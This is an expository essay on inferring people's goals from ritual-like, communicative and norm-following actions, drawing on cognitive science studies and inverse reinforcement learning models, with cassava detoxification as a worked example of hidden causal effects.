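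Participants might still have answered "communicating" only because they could think of nothing else. Royka and colleagues asked another group to explain the paths without mentioning signals, and to rate how hard this was. The difficulty did not rise significantly with rarity. This result is not quite conclusive, since the correlation was 0.10 in the first experiment but 0.38 in the repeat.

The full model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.77. They were too low for paths that went back over themselves and too high for paths that wandered in one general direction. Royka and colleagues attribute both errors to how soon a path rules out an ordinary errand. A path that turns back does so quickly, while a wandering path looks like an errand at first. Without these two kinds of path, the correlation rose to 0.90. Removing badly fitted cases raises most correlations, so this increase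 is weaker evidence for the role of speed than a successful prediction about new paths would be.

The other studies used videos of a woman who stops stirring a bowl, moves her hands and goes back to stirring. She made six practical movements, such as wiping her hands. Each had an ordinary version, a "rare" version performed where it could serve no practical purpose, and a version repeated three times. In one study, participants saw an ordinary version beside a rare or repeated one and chose the one in which she was communicating. Random guessing would pick the rare or repeated version 50% of the time.

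| Participants | Chose the rare version | Chose the repeated version |
|---|---|---|
| 40 US students | 84% | 91% |
| 40 residents of San Borja, a Bolivian market town | 61% | 76% |
| 120 Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon | 56% | 63% |

Another 60 Tsimane' gave similar answers about a different actor (58% and 61%). Every group leaned the same way, but the Tsimane' did so only slightly. Royka and colleagues suggest that familiarity with experiments may explain the difference, but warn that the groups may have understood the task differently.

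In another study, 59 Americans and 59 Tsimane' judged whether a woman was alone in a room or with someone out of sight. When her movement was both rare and repeated, Americans said someone else was there in 95% of trials and Tsimane' in 79%. When it was ordinary, Americans said she was alone in 75% of trials and Tsimane' in 68%. Another 100 Americans and 32 Tsimane' explained in their own words what she was doing. For the rare, repeated movements, among answers that gave either a practical purpose or a message, 81% of the Americans' and 62% of the Tsimane's gave a message.

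Most of these tasks suggested to participants that an action might be a message. The instructions for the audience study, for example, said that about half the videos involved a second person. The results therefore show which movements people pick out as messages when they are looking for them, but are weaker evidence of how often people would think of a message unprompted. The free explanations are better evidence of that, although the practice examples had included a woman pointing something out to somebody.

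The account also separates messages from movements that carry none. If a hidden obstacle or a mistake explains the movement, it is still practical. If no practical goal explains it and nobody is there to see it, people infer that the movement itself is the goal, as Schachner and Carey found. Royka and colleagues replicated that result and found that people inferred a message instead when an observer was present. They suggest that people may see an action as ritual when neither a practical goal nor a message explains it. On that view, the dish would look less like a ritual if a message explained it.

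Making an action useless doesn't always make it look more like a message. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, filmed 30 actions, such as drinking from a mug, in three settings and asked 30 students how communicative each video was. The average rating out of 7 was 5.29 when the object stood untouched on the table within reach, 4.23 when the actress held it, and 3.87 when there was no object. Only 42% of descriptions identified the intended action when there was no object, compared with 85% when the object was on the table. The students decided for themselves what "communicative" meant, so some may have rated how clear the video was. But clarity can't fully explain the ratings, because the actions were clearest when the actress held the object. At least for mimed actions, people seem to need to recognise a practical goal and also see that the person isn't really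 pursuing it. Raising an empty cup in a toast would meet that condition better than circling a table.

### Teaching a robot by departing from expert behaviour

People also have a reason to communicate when they know a robot is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the person and the robot as players in a game with a shared payoff, in which only the person knows the reward function. In its main example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

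An expert who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she preferred, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this and initially treats every θ as equally likely. If she makes two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. When θ is really 0.49, her options compare as follows.

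| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one paperclip and one staple is worth 51 in total whatever θ is, while making two paperclips is worth 92θ and making two staples is worth 92(1 − θ). So she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

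A robot that assumes she is an ordinary expert concludes that she is exactly indifferent between the two items. This does no harm in the original task, because the robot still makes what she wanted. But suppose θ is 0.45 and the robot must later choose between making 100 paperclips and 95 staples. It will make the paperclips, which are worth 45 to her, even though the staples are worth 52.25.

People do depart from efficient behaviour in order to teach. In an experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, 58 people moved across a grid on which some colours were safe and others cost points. Half simply did the task, while the other half knew that a partner would learn the colours by watching them. The demonstrators returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others, and often looped back and forth between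 safe colours. The paper's model explains this by supposing that people choose a path in proportion to

P(observer infers the true reward | path)^α

where α sets how reliably they choose the most informative path. Looping makes sense if each pass over a safe colour adds evidence and going back costs little.

A standard IRL algorithm learned the colours better from the demonstrators than from people who were just doing the task, even though it wrongly assumed that everyone was just doing the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the same advantage in simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A teacher's detours help a learner that takes actions literally because she chooses them for such a learner. A ritual message is usually meant for someone else, who shares its conventions, so a robot watching the dish cross the table gets no such help. It still has to either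 treat the gesture as noise or infer a spurious reward for where the dish ends up.

It may seem safer, then, to assume that people are communicating. Milli and Dragan prove that for teaching the opposite is true. If U(person, robot's assumption) is the shared payoff, then

U(teaching, teaching) ≥ U(teaching, ordinary) ≥ U(ordinary, ordinary) ≥ U(ordinary, teaching)

The outer inequalities hold because a robot does best when its assumption is correct. The middle one holds because a teacher adapts to a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, so she does at least as well as someone who ignores the robot. Wrongly assuming teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan tested both assumptions on the data from the coloured grid. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching was slightly but not significantly less accurate.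 They suspect that people vary in how much they teach. The proof doesn't directly cover ritual, because a worshipper isn't adapting her behaviour to a robot. But the lawn example shows how an observer who expects a message can read too much into an ordinary act.

### Acts that express a relationship

Actions can communicate things other than information about the world. *Non-instrumental actions can communicate roles and relationships, not just rituals* (Thomas, Radkani and Hung, 2022) argues that acts such as bowing and kissing communicate a commitment to a relationship between two people, or a role within it. The value of a bow then depends on who receives it. A learner that records only posture will see a student bow on some occasions and not on others, and may fit a low β to her behaviour. If it also records who is present, it may find that she always bows to her teacher and never to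 her younger cousin.

Milli and Dragan's bonus can't explain why a student bows to the same teacher every morning for years. It rewards changes in belief, and over a series of occasions these add up to the last belief minus the first, so the total bonus can never exceed κ, no matter how often she bows. That suits a lesson, which is complete once the learner understands. To explain the daily bow, the reward has to depend on what the teacher believes each day, and his belief has to weaken if she stops bowing, so that by bowing she tells him something like "I still respect you".

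Thomas and colleagues say it is unclear when people understand such acts in terms of relationships and when in terms of ritual. They cite a study in which young children inferred close relationships from saliva sharing. The study is good evidence that observers learn about relationships from such acts, but it doesn't show that people do them to inform anyone, because people can share a spoon without caring what an onlooker concludes.

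### Solitary ritual, prayer and performers who deny any message

The man with the book circles his table when he is alone. With no observer, the belief term is zero, so the formula predicts that he will walk straight to the shelf. A designer could explain the circling by supposing that he is rehearsing, or addressing an imagined onlooker or his future self, but if the designer can always add an imagined audience, no behaviour can count against the theory. Royka and colleagues' participants readily inferred an unseen person from a movement's form, so a learner that copied their judgements might well wrongly infer that the man has an audience.

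Prayer is different because the performer herself believes that someone is listening. The formula still applies, because her choice depends on her own model of the observer, and that observer need not exist. A learner would have to include the god or ancestor in its model of her beliefs, but not in its model of the world. A god who already knows everything is a harder case, because if b_before(m) is 1, no prayer can raise it and the belief term is zero. The theory therefore fits prayers to an all-knowing god less well than offerings to an ancestor who may not have noticed his descendants' gratitude. Someone who prays to an all-knowing god may instead be obeying an instruction to pray, or may value addressing God for its own sake.

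Some performers say they mean nothing by a ritual and are only doing what their elders did. This counts against the theory that the ritual is a message but does not refute it, because people can communicate without being able to explain how. Ho and colleagues describe the problem a communicator solves without committing to a particular mental process. The communication may also have taken place when the ritual was taught. *If you presume relevance, you don't need a bifocal lens* argues that the role of communication in passing on knowledge can explain why people copy some actions faithfully, without a strict divide between instrumental and ritual-like actions. An elder who carefully demonstrated each step could have communicated that every step matters, while the person who now repeats the steps alone might be communicating nothing.

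### What would count for or against a message

An observer can learn something from almost any act, so the gesture is a message only if the woman's behaviour depends on what her sister can learn from it. Several changes in the situation would test whether it does.

| Change | If the gesture is a message | If the movement itself is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The sister leaves | She makes it less often or stops | She continues |
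| A screen blocks the sister's view | She waits, moves the screen or speaks | She continues behind the screen |
| The sister has already heard the news by telephone | She makes it less often or stops | She continues |
| The sister misunderstands | She repeats or exaggerates it | She does it as before |

With the earlier numbers, such evidence could build up quickly. Suppose the sister is away for five evenings and the woman moves the dish on all five. If the gesture is a message, the probability of this is 0.27⁵, or about 0.0014. If she values the movement itself enough to make it 88% of the time whoever is there, the probability is about 0.53, so the five evenings favour this second explanation by roughly 380 to 1. This assumes that she knows her sister is away and isn't acting out of habit, since a habit acquired as a message might last for weeks after the audience has gone.

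If she stops when her sister leaves, the interpretation is less certain. She may have been sending a message, or she may have moved the dish only because her sister would disapprove if she didn't. The telephone call helps to separate these explanations. Once the call has delivered the news, a message about the quarrel is redundant, but she has no reason to expect less disapproval for leaving the dish where it is. The test works less well for a greeting or a bow, because the other person may want to be shown respect again tomorrow.

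## Reading the action as a group convention

The woman with the dish may expect her sister's disapproval because the whole family moves the dish before eating. An observer who watches only her cannot tell a family custom from a private taste, since either would produce the same gesture every evening. Watching her relatives can help, because they are more likely to share a custom than a private taste.

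Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, use this difference to model how people infer norms. They define a norm as an injunction that requires, recommends or prohibits an action for everyone in a social setting. In their example, a visitor to a foreign cafeteria sees someone carry a tray across the room to return it. That person may like returning trays, or there may be a rule. If another diner then leaves a tray behind, a rule seems less likely, but if someone scolds that diner, it seems likely again.

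### How five people change the inference

As an invented example, suppose one person in five enjoys moving an empty dish before dinner and always does it. The others move it only if there is a norm, in which case seven in eight of them do, so 90% of people move the dish. The observer starts with a 10% probability that a norm exists. Each new person the observer sees moving the dish multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5.

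| People seen moving the dish | Odds of a norm | Probability of a norm | Probability that the first woman enjoys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% | 20% |
| One | 1 to 2 | 33% | 74% |
| Two | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 46% |
| Three | 10 to 1 | 91% | 29% |
| Five | 205 to 1 | 99.5% | 23% |

When we have seen the woman move a dish once, the best guess is that she likes moving dishes. Once four other people have done the same, that guess is probably wrong, even though she has done nothing new. Their actions make it likely that she is following a group convention, in which case her gesture is weak evidence of her tastes.

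Watching the same woman for five evenings would leave the odds at 1 to 2, because she would repeat the gesture whether she enjoys it or is following a norm. For the same reason, watching one man circle his table on 20 mornings could never show whether he was following a custom.

If the fifth person leaves the dish alone, the odds fall from about 46:1 to about 6:1. If someone then rebukes him, and a rebuke is ten times as likely with a norm as without one, the odds rise to 57:1.

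The calculation assumes that, without a norm, people behave independently of one another. But five relatives may share a taste because they grew up together, or they may all be avoiding the same dripping lamp. Observing all five would then provide little more evidence of a norm than observing one. Guests who married into the family, or the same family eating in another room, would provide better evidence than a sixth relative.

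### Trays and litter

Tan and Ong's model has an actor, who may comply with a norm, and a judge, who may enforce it. Each has a desire and takes an action. The model comes in three main versions:

- In the "fully connected" version, the norm affects both what people want and, separately, what they do.
- In the "joint effect" version, norms and desires both affect actions, but the norm doesn't change what anyone wants. The dish example works this way.
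- In the "desire mediation" version, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

They tested these on 200 Americans with two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches unseen. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street in front of an unseen Darcy. Some participants estimated how common the norm and the desires were and how each would affect behaviour, and Tan and Ong used their answers to set the model's parameters. Others, about 50 for each story, judged how likely the norm and the desires were after seeing what people did. The table shows how closely those judgements correlated with the predictions of each version of the model and of two cut-down versions.

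| Version | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, participants thought a norm was less likely after a breach and more likely again after a rebuke. Tan and Ong favour the fully connected version, mainly because participants said that a norm changes both what people want and what they do when their wants stay the same. The correlations support that version only in the litter story. In the tray story, a model with no norm did just as well. Tan and Ong suggest that littering distinguishes the versions better because a prohibition usually conflicts with what people want.

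The choice of version affects what a learner infers about the woman's values. If living under the norm leads 60% of people to enjoy moving the dish, instead of 20%, the probability that she enjoys it after five sightings is 63% instead of 23%.

The norms in the experiment are not much like ritual, since returning trays and not littering have obvious practical benefits. Many participants were also sure that the norms existed before they saw anyone act. The experiment had only one actor and one judge, so it didn't test whether people grow more confident when one person after another does the same thing, as in the dish example. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) applies Bayesian norm learning to Markov games, in which many agents act in the same environment.

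### Why a shared detour is better evidence than a shared shortcut

If two people take the shortest path to a door, the match is not evidence of a convention, because the door explains both paths. If they both take the same pointless detour, coincidence is a poor explanation. This evidence can be stronger than in the dish example, in which a fifth of people were assumed to enjoy the gesture. If only one person in a hundred enjoyed it, the odds of a norm would be about 10 to 1 after one sighting and about 850 to 1 after two.

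Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, tested whether 15-month-olds draw a similar distinction. The infants watched cartoon shapes with eyes. A yellow circle followed one character through a winding maze, which was the only way to reach some stars. It followed another along an equally winding path across an empty enclosure, where both could have gone straight. The two characters then moved apart, and the circle went after one of them. Bas and Mascaro timed how long the infants looked, because infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect.

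The infants looked for an average of 21.4 seconds when the circle chose the efficient character from the maze and 14.0 seconds when it chose the one who had wandered for no reason, so they had apparently expected it to prefer the wanderer. The pattern reversed in another group, where the circle had watched the two characters without following either. Those infants looked for 10.1 seconds when it chose the efficient character and 17.5 seconds when it chose the wanderer. Infants seem to expect observers to avoid someone who acts oddly alone, but to expect anyone who joins in to like the person who started it.

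Each group had only 16 infants, all from the Lyon area, and Bas and Mascaro excluded another 13 for reasons such as crying. They say infants may have noticed that the wandering path was unpredictable, not that it was inefficient. They also didn't test whether infants take such behaviour as a norm. The result therefore supports the idea that shared inefficiency is evidence of a social tie, which is weaker than the claim that it is evidence of a rule.

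Older children and adults reason in a similar way about objects. In studies that Bas and Mascaro describe, participants thought one of two identical toy train tracks was more likely to have been copied from the other when the layout was inefficient. An algorithm that compares people could likewise give little weight to any similarity that the surroundings explain.

### Constraint, penalty or reward

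Once a learner has concluded that a norm exists, it still has to decide how to represent it in the behavioural model or the reward function. There are at least three ways to do this.

A norm can be a constraint that removes actions from the list of options. The Boltzmann rule then applies only to the remaining actions, and the removed ones have a probability of zero. For the man who circles his table, the norm may remove the option of walking directly to the shelf.

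A norm can also be modelled as a penalty. If p is the chance that someone notices a breach and F is how unpleasant the reaction is, the expected penalty for breaking the norm is pF. Finally, a norm can be modelled as a reward for belonging, B, which a person receives for doing what her group does when the group can see her.

Suppose that moving the dish takes 1 unit of effort, β is 1, and leaving it gives the woman a 50% chance of a rebuke with a utility of −4, so the expected penalty is 2. Alternatively, suppose that there are no rebukes and the belonging she gets from moving the dish is worth 2. Either way, moving the dish is better by 1, and she moves it 73% of the time. Subtracting 2 from one option has the same effect on her choice as adding 2 to the other. An observer therefore can't distinguish a penalty from a reward using records of ordinary dinners alone, but can do so by observing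 her when the situation changes.

| Change | Constraint | Penalty for breach | Reward for belonging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family still watches but no longer rebukes anyone | She moves the dish 100% of the time | 27% | 73% |
| She eats alone and the family will never know | 100% if she takes the rule with her, 27% if it applies only at the family table | 27% | 27% |
| She may skip a dinner that is otherwise worth nothing to her | She attends 27% of the time | 33% | 79% |

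The last row separates the penalty from the reward for belonging most clearly, because someone who only fears a rebuke can stay at home, while someone who wants to belong has to turn up. The middle row is less decisive because a person may value living as her people do even when nobody will find out. A reward for belonging then predicts the same behaviour as a rule she follows wherever she goes.

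A robot should also help her differently in each case. If she fears a rebuke, it can move the dish for her or cover for her when she forgets. If she wants to belong, she may need the others to see her do it herself. If leaving the dish in place isn't an option for her, the robot shouldn't keep suggesting it.

Tan and Ong call norms constraints, but they say that a norm's direct effect on action could be either an expected social cost or a normative force of its own. Their experiment can't distinguish the two because participants only judged whether a norm made an action more likely.

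### Bifocal stance theory

*Tradition and invention* (Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse, 2022) gives the fullest psychological account of the idea that belonging is the reward. Its bifocal stance theory describes two stances people take when learning from one another. A learner who takes the instrumental stance expects an action to achieve some end through physical causes that someone could in principle discover, so she concentrates on the result and may change the steps. When she takes the ritual stance, she either expects no end or assumes that some of the steps contribute to an end in a way nobody could discover. She then copies the details closely and gains affiliation with the group.

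People observing an action can take either an instrumental or a ritual stance towards it, and can switch between them within seconds. Jagiello and colleagues argue that most social learning mixes the two. They cite the anthropologist Edmund Leach, who described gardening among the Kachin of highland Burma as a blend of work that makes plants grow and decorative touches that identify the gardener as Kachin. Several cues favour the ritual stance, including people acting in unison, talk of how one ought to do things, and a sequence of actions that ends where it began. Watching a popular member of the group should also prompt it more than watching one who is only skilful.

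Part of their argument is historical. If people copied only to get results, they would gradually drop the steps that made no difference, and useless practices would die out. Many have lasted for centuries, so something else must sustain them. Arbitrary gestures mark group membership better than useful techniques, which spread from group to group. This argument shows that copying for results alone can't explain why these practices last if learners can tell which steps matter. Where they can't, copying everything may take less effort than working out what the other person intends, as Vélez, Wu and Cushman suggest.

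The theory also gives a reason not to infer a purpose from a shared act. Jagiello and colleagues describe fieldwork by Humphrey and Laidlaw, who asked Jain worshippers in India why they place a flower on an idol. Some said it helps their spiritual knowledge to blossom, others that the scent makes worship more pleasant, and others that it means nothing and Jains just do it. An IRL algorithm that pooled their behaviour would find the act very regular, but there is no single purpose behind it to recover.

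Participants who copy a ritual to affiliate with a group may not know that this is their goal. Jagiello and colleagues imagine a boy who sees an adult cross herself in church. He may consciously copy her because he wants the congregation to accept him. Or the cues may trigger the ritual stance automatically, and he copies her with a vague expectation that something good will come from other people. They leave open which is more common and propose comparing the reasons people give with the cues that changed how closely they copied. If the process is often automatic, that is another reason for a learner not to rely on people's own explanations.

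### Children who gave up stickers

If affiliation is a real reward, people should sometimes give up other rewards for it. Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Children's distinct drive to reproduce costly rituals*, using a task in which copying could mean winning fewer stickers. They gave 93 children aged four to six one minute to drop tokens into a tube, with a sticker for each of four lines that the tokens reached. Each child had three turns and could win up to 12 stickers.

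Some children first watched an adult lay out tokens on the floor in three identical diamonds, alternating black and white and naming the colours, before she put any into the tube. This left her time to win only one sticker. Others watched an adult put the tokens straight into the tube, counting them, but so slowly that she also won only one sticker. The rest saw no demonstration.

| Demonstration | Stickers won out of 12 | Demonstrated actions copied |
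|---|---|---|
| Diamond patterns | 5.87 | 57% |
| Slow and direct | 10.13 | 32% |
| None | 10.35 | Not applicable |

The percentages in the last column come from different lists of actions, and children do some of these actions, such as putting tokens in one at a time, even without a demonstration. The actions that used up time are more telling. Children laid tokens in the pattern in about half of their turns but copied the slowness in only about 9%. They evidently understood that going slowly was losing them stickers, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain why they copied the patterns.

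An IRL algorithm with stickers as the only reward would fairly accurately describe the children who saw the slow demonstration. It would make the other children look careless, although the two groups differed only in what an adult had shown them.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the result as a strong motivation to learn rituals, which help people show commitment to a group. But they deliberately avoided mentioning a group or how people usually do things, and they did not measure whether children expected acceptance. The adult introduced the demonstration as how to play the game, so some children may have thought the patterns were a rule. Children may also have copied the movements because making diamonds is more fun than moving slowly. The study shows that children will give something up to copy a ritual-like sequence, but it doesn't show why they do so.

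Contrary to the researchers' prediction that copying would hold steady, the children who saw the patterns copied them less closely on each turn, with rates of 66%, 56% and then 48%. The researchers suggest that the children may have put their own interests first or thought that once was enough. The sacrifice didn't shrink, however, because the other children improved as well. The gap in stickers between the two groups was 1.37 on the first turn and 1.36 on the last. Most of the families were Western and well educated, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

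### Whether acceptance is just another payoff

The psychologist Thomas Zentall objects that a separate ritual stance is unnecessary. He sees acceptance as a reward, like food or stickers, so in his view a person who copies a ritual to fit in is acting instrumentally.

In *Bifocal Stance Theory*, their reply to commentators, Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse admit that wanting to belong is technically a goal, but they reserve "instrumental" for goals reached through physical causes. They say social rewards are less tangible and call for a different degree of accuracy in copying. If every motive counts as instrumental, the word no longer helps explain why people copy some actions exactly and improve on others.

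Zentall is right about the mathematics. A reward function can include acceptance as easily as stickers, and once it does, performing every step of the ceremony may be the most efficient way to obtain it. But the reply identifies a distinction that the model's designer has to get right, between payoffs that come through a physical cause and payoffs that come through other people's recognition of the act. A shortcut that produces the same physical result earns the first kind but loses the second. For example, a robot might learn that the family wants the dish on the right and build a table that tips it there. The dish would end up in the intended place, but the robot would not have performed the act that the family recognises.

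A further objection is that real ceremonies mix social and practical rewards. Packer and Cole point out that institutional ceremonies have conscious goals, such as conferring rank. Jagiello and colleagues themselves write that belonging to a group brings practical rewards, including resources, mates, cooperation and protection. They answer that a ceremony can have a goal without being instrumental in their sense. People know that the tap of a sword makes a man a knight, but they don't expect a physical explanation of how. This shows that people can reach a practical reward by a social route, but not that the woman at the table wants to belong for its own sake.

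Jagiello and colleagues cite findings that leaving children out of a ball-passing game affects how faithfully they copy a sequence of actions. They ask what besides a social motive could explain this, since the demonstration was the same. They also propose a stronger test, which would compare excluded children who get no eye contact or other teaching signals with included children who get them. Their theory predicts that the excluded children would copy more closely. Even that result would not show whether those children wanted company itself or the things that company brings.

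Substitution would test Zentall's view more directly. If acceptance is just a payoff, a person who can earn it more easily another way, perhaps by bringing a good dessert, should care less about the dish. If she moves the dish just as reliably when her place in the family is secure, she probably isn't doing it for acceptance, though habit could produce the same result for a while.

Thomas and colleagues argued that bows and kisses communicate relationships. Jagiello and colleagues also reply to this argument, saying that styles of kissing mark groups, since British, French and Italian greetings differ. They add that their theory concerns why people copy, and a teacher who receives a bow isn't being asked to copy it. The two accounts are therefore compatible. A student may have learned how to bow from her group and now bow to express respect for one person.

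### Rules with no direct benefit

A convention can benefit a group even if no single act of following it benefits anyone. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) distinguish important rules, such as those governing sharing or forbidding harm, from "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. They prove in a formal model that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs, provided that following those rules does not itself lower anyone's payoff. Their simulations also show that silly rules make groups more robust and better at adapting.

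Silly rules give people more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules. Suppose someone has just joined a household and wants to know whether its members would stand up for her if a relative stole from her. Thefts are rare, so she could wait years to find out. But if someone forgets the dish at one dinner in ten, she will see about three breaches in her first month and how the others react. Their reactions help her only if people who enforce the trivial rule also tend to enforce the serious one.

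*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It reports that silly rules help these agents learn to comply with rules and to punish breaches reliably. Jagiello and colleagues ask how punishment begins in models where agents learn to punish. Approval can explain why punishing spreads, but someone had to punish before there was any approval to gain.

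These results concern what rules do for a group, not what its members value. The woman may move the dish every evening without knowing that it shows newcomers how firmly the family enforces its rules. An IRL algorithm that included this benefit in her reward function would attribute to her a goal she doesn't have. The benefit still matters to a robot's designer, because a robot that persuades the family to drop a pointless custom saves them a little effort but may also remove their easiest way of seeing that they still hold one another to account. The proof assumes that silly rules impose no burden, so it doesn't support customs that are painful or expensive. Both studies simulate agents and don't infer anyone's values from recorded behaviour.

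### Comparing groups

Watching more than one group can correct the mistake of reading a convention as a personal preference, which watching a single group encourages. Suppose that everyone in one village moves the dish from left to right, and in the next village from right to left. If an algorithm pools the data from both villages, each direction appears half the time, and the algorithm infers that nobody cares which way the dish goes. Fitting each village separately leads it to infer that the two villages have opposite tastes.

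Both conclusions may be wrong, because the villagers may all value doing it the way the people around them do. If the state includes the local custom, one reward function can represent this and fit both villages. Separate rewards fit equally well, so the comparison alone doesn't settle the matter. Someone who marries into the other village can provide better evidence. If she prefers left to right, she will want to keep doing it, and if she wants to follow local custom, she will change direction. But she might also keep her old direction out of loyalty to the village she left, so the designer has to consider which group she thinks of as her own.

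## When an apparent ritual has a hidden practical effect

People may also share an act that looks pointless because it has a practical effect. The woman's relatives might all move the dish to keep the table clean, because a lamp drips oil there after dusk. The observer's mistake would then be about the lamp rather than about an unusual desire in the family.

Whether an act is causally opaque depends on the observer. The dripping lamp is outside the view of a camera trained on the dish, but the family knows about it. Other practices are opaque even to the people who carry them out, and some of these practices protect their health.

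### Why people don't just boil bitter cassava

Cassava is a starchy root and a staple food for more than half a billion people. Its bitter varieties contain linamarin, a compound that releases cyanide. People preparing bitter cassava may peel and grate the roots, leave the wet mash to ferment, and press out the liquid before cooking it. To an observer who thinks of cassava as a kind of potato, all the steps before cooking would look like ritual.

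The steps do have a chemical effect. According to the medical review *Konzo*, the plant stores linamarin inside its cells and keeps the enzyme that breaks it down in the cell walls. Damaging the root brings the two together, and the enzyme turns linamarin into acetone cyanohydrin, which breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* explains that grating helps because it opens the cells.

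Boiling, baking or frying fresh roots, the obvious shortcut, usually leaves at least half of the cyanide, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, probably because heat disables the enzyme before it has broken down the compounds that release cyanide. By contrast, *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* reports that traditional fermentation reduces the root's capacity to release cyanide by more than 90%.

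Even removing 90% of the cyanide may not be enough. Fresh bitter roots often contain 100 to 500 mg per kilogram, so the worst would still have 50, and the international limit for cassava flour is 10. Pressing removes more, which matters partly because fermentation makes the cassava acidic. Acetone cyanohydrin breaks down readily above pH 5, but *Konzo* notes that in gari, a common cassava product, it is quite stable at pH 4.2 and comes off only slowly even at 100°C. Pressing removes it with the liquid.

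Some of the published figures are rough. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* reports that peeling removes half of the toxin, but also gives concentrations of 650 parts per million in bitter peel and 310 in the flesh. Both can be true of the same root only if the peel makes up about a third of its weight. The overall effect isn't in doubt, though, because chemists can measure the cyanide directly.

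A cook could hardly discover this by trial and error. Long exposure to small doses can cause konzo, an irreversible disease of the nerves that control movement. Someone who skipped a step might stay healthy for a long time, and would have little reason to blame the missing step when they fell ill.

### How a missing causal link creates a false reward

Suppose that processing bitter roots takes c more units of effort than boiling them, and that it spares the cook an expected harm of h. The meal is worth the same either way, so

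Q(process) − Q(boil) = h − c

With invented values of 4 for c and 8 for h, processing is better by 4. If β is 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the cook processes the roots 98% of the time.

If the learner's transition function contains no link between boiled roots and illness, it sets h to 0. Processing then looks worse by 4, and the learner predicts it only 2% of the time. When the cook processes the roots every day, the learner makes one of the mistakes it made with the man who circles his table. It may infer that she acts at random. Or, if it can assign reward to the steps themselves, a reward of 8 restores the 98% exactly, and the learner infers that she values grating and pressing as much as she actually values avoiding poison.

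Observing the cook prepare sweet cassava can correct this, but more observations of bitter roots can't, because both explanations predict the same behaviour for them. Peeled sweet cassava is safe to eat after boiling alone, so a cook who knows this and cares only about safety will boil it directly about 98% of the time. A cook who enjoys the extra steps will usually follow them for sweet roots too, and will boil the roots directly only about 2% of the time. Seeing her boil one sweet root directly therefore favours the safety explanation by about 55 to 1.

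This suggests that the steps have something to do with the roots, so a learner should examine the roots next. It doesn't prove that she knows about the poison, because she may have inherited a script that applies only to bitter roots.

### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

A learner can allow for the missing link by treating the cook's beliefs about the world as unknown too. Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu (2023), in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, write the inference as

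P(B, R | A) ∝ P(A | B, R) P(B, R)

A is what the person does, R is her reward function, and B is her beliefs about how the world works. In the cassava example, one candidate pair of R and B is an ordinary wish to stay healthy and the belief that boiled bitter roots are harmful. Another is a love of grating and the belief that boiled bitter roots are safe.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) shows how to update such a list one action at a time. The observer starts with every combination of a possible goal g and a possible initial state of the world, and gives each a weight w equal to its prior probability. After each action, the weight changes:

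w ← w × P(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, g)

The model assumes that the person knows her environment perfectly, so the observer treats her beliefs as facts about the world. The observer could therefore learn from the cook that bitter roots are dangerous, but could wrongly conclude from a rain dance that dancing brings rain. The method also can't identify a danger that is missing from the list, just as Bayesian IRL can't identify a reward with zero prior probability.

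Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, drop the assumption that the person is right. They use the maximum causal entropy model, with the formulas

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where s′ comes from T

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q depends on the transition function T. IRL normally sets T to the real transitions. Reddy and colleagues instead set T to the transitions the person expects, so an action that fails in reality can still make sense to her.

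In their method, the person first performs several tasks whose rewards the researchers already know, and the algorithm finds the T that makes her actions most likely. It then keeps this T and infers her reward in a new task. The researchers use several training tasks because, with only one, the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything she did. They sometimes also assume that she expects only results that some action could really bring about.

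In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of a demonstrator with false beliefs. It learned the rewards accurately when it used the beliefs inferred by Reddy and colleagues' algorithm. A rival method that inferred beliefs and rewards simultaneously did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's work on the difficulty of inferring someone's rationality and rewards together. The training tasks provide information that behaviour alone can't, because their rewards are already known. To use the method on the cook, a designer would need other tasks that depend on the same beliefs about cassava and in which her aims are already clear.

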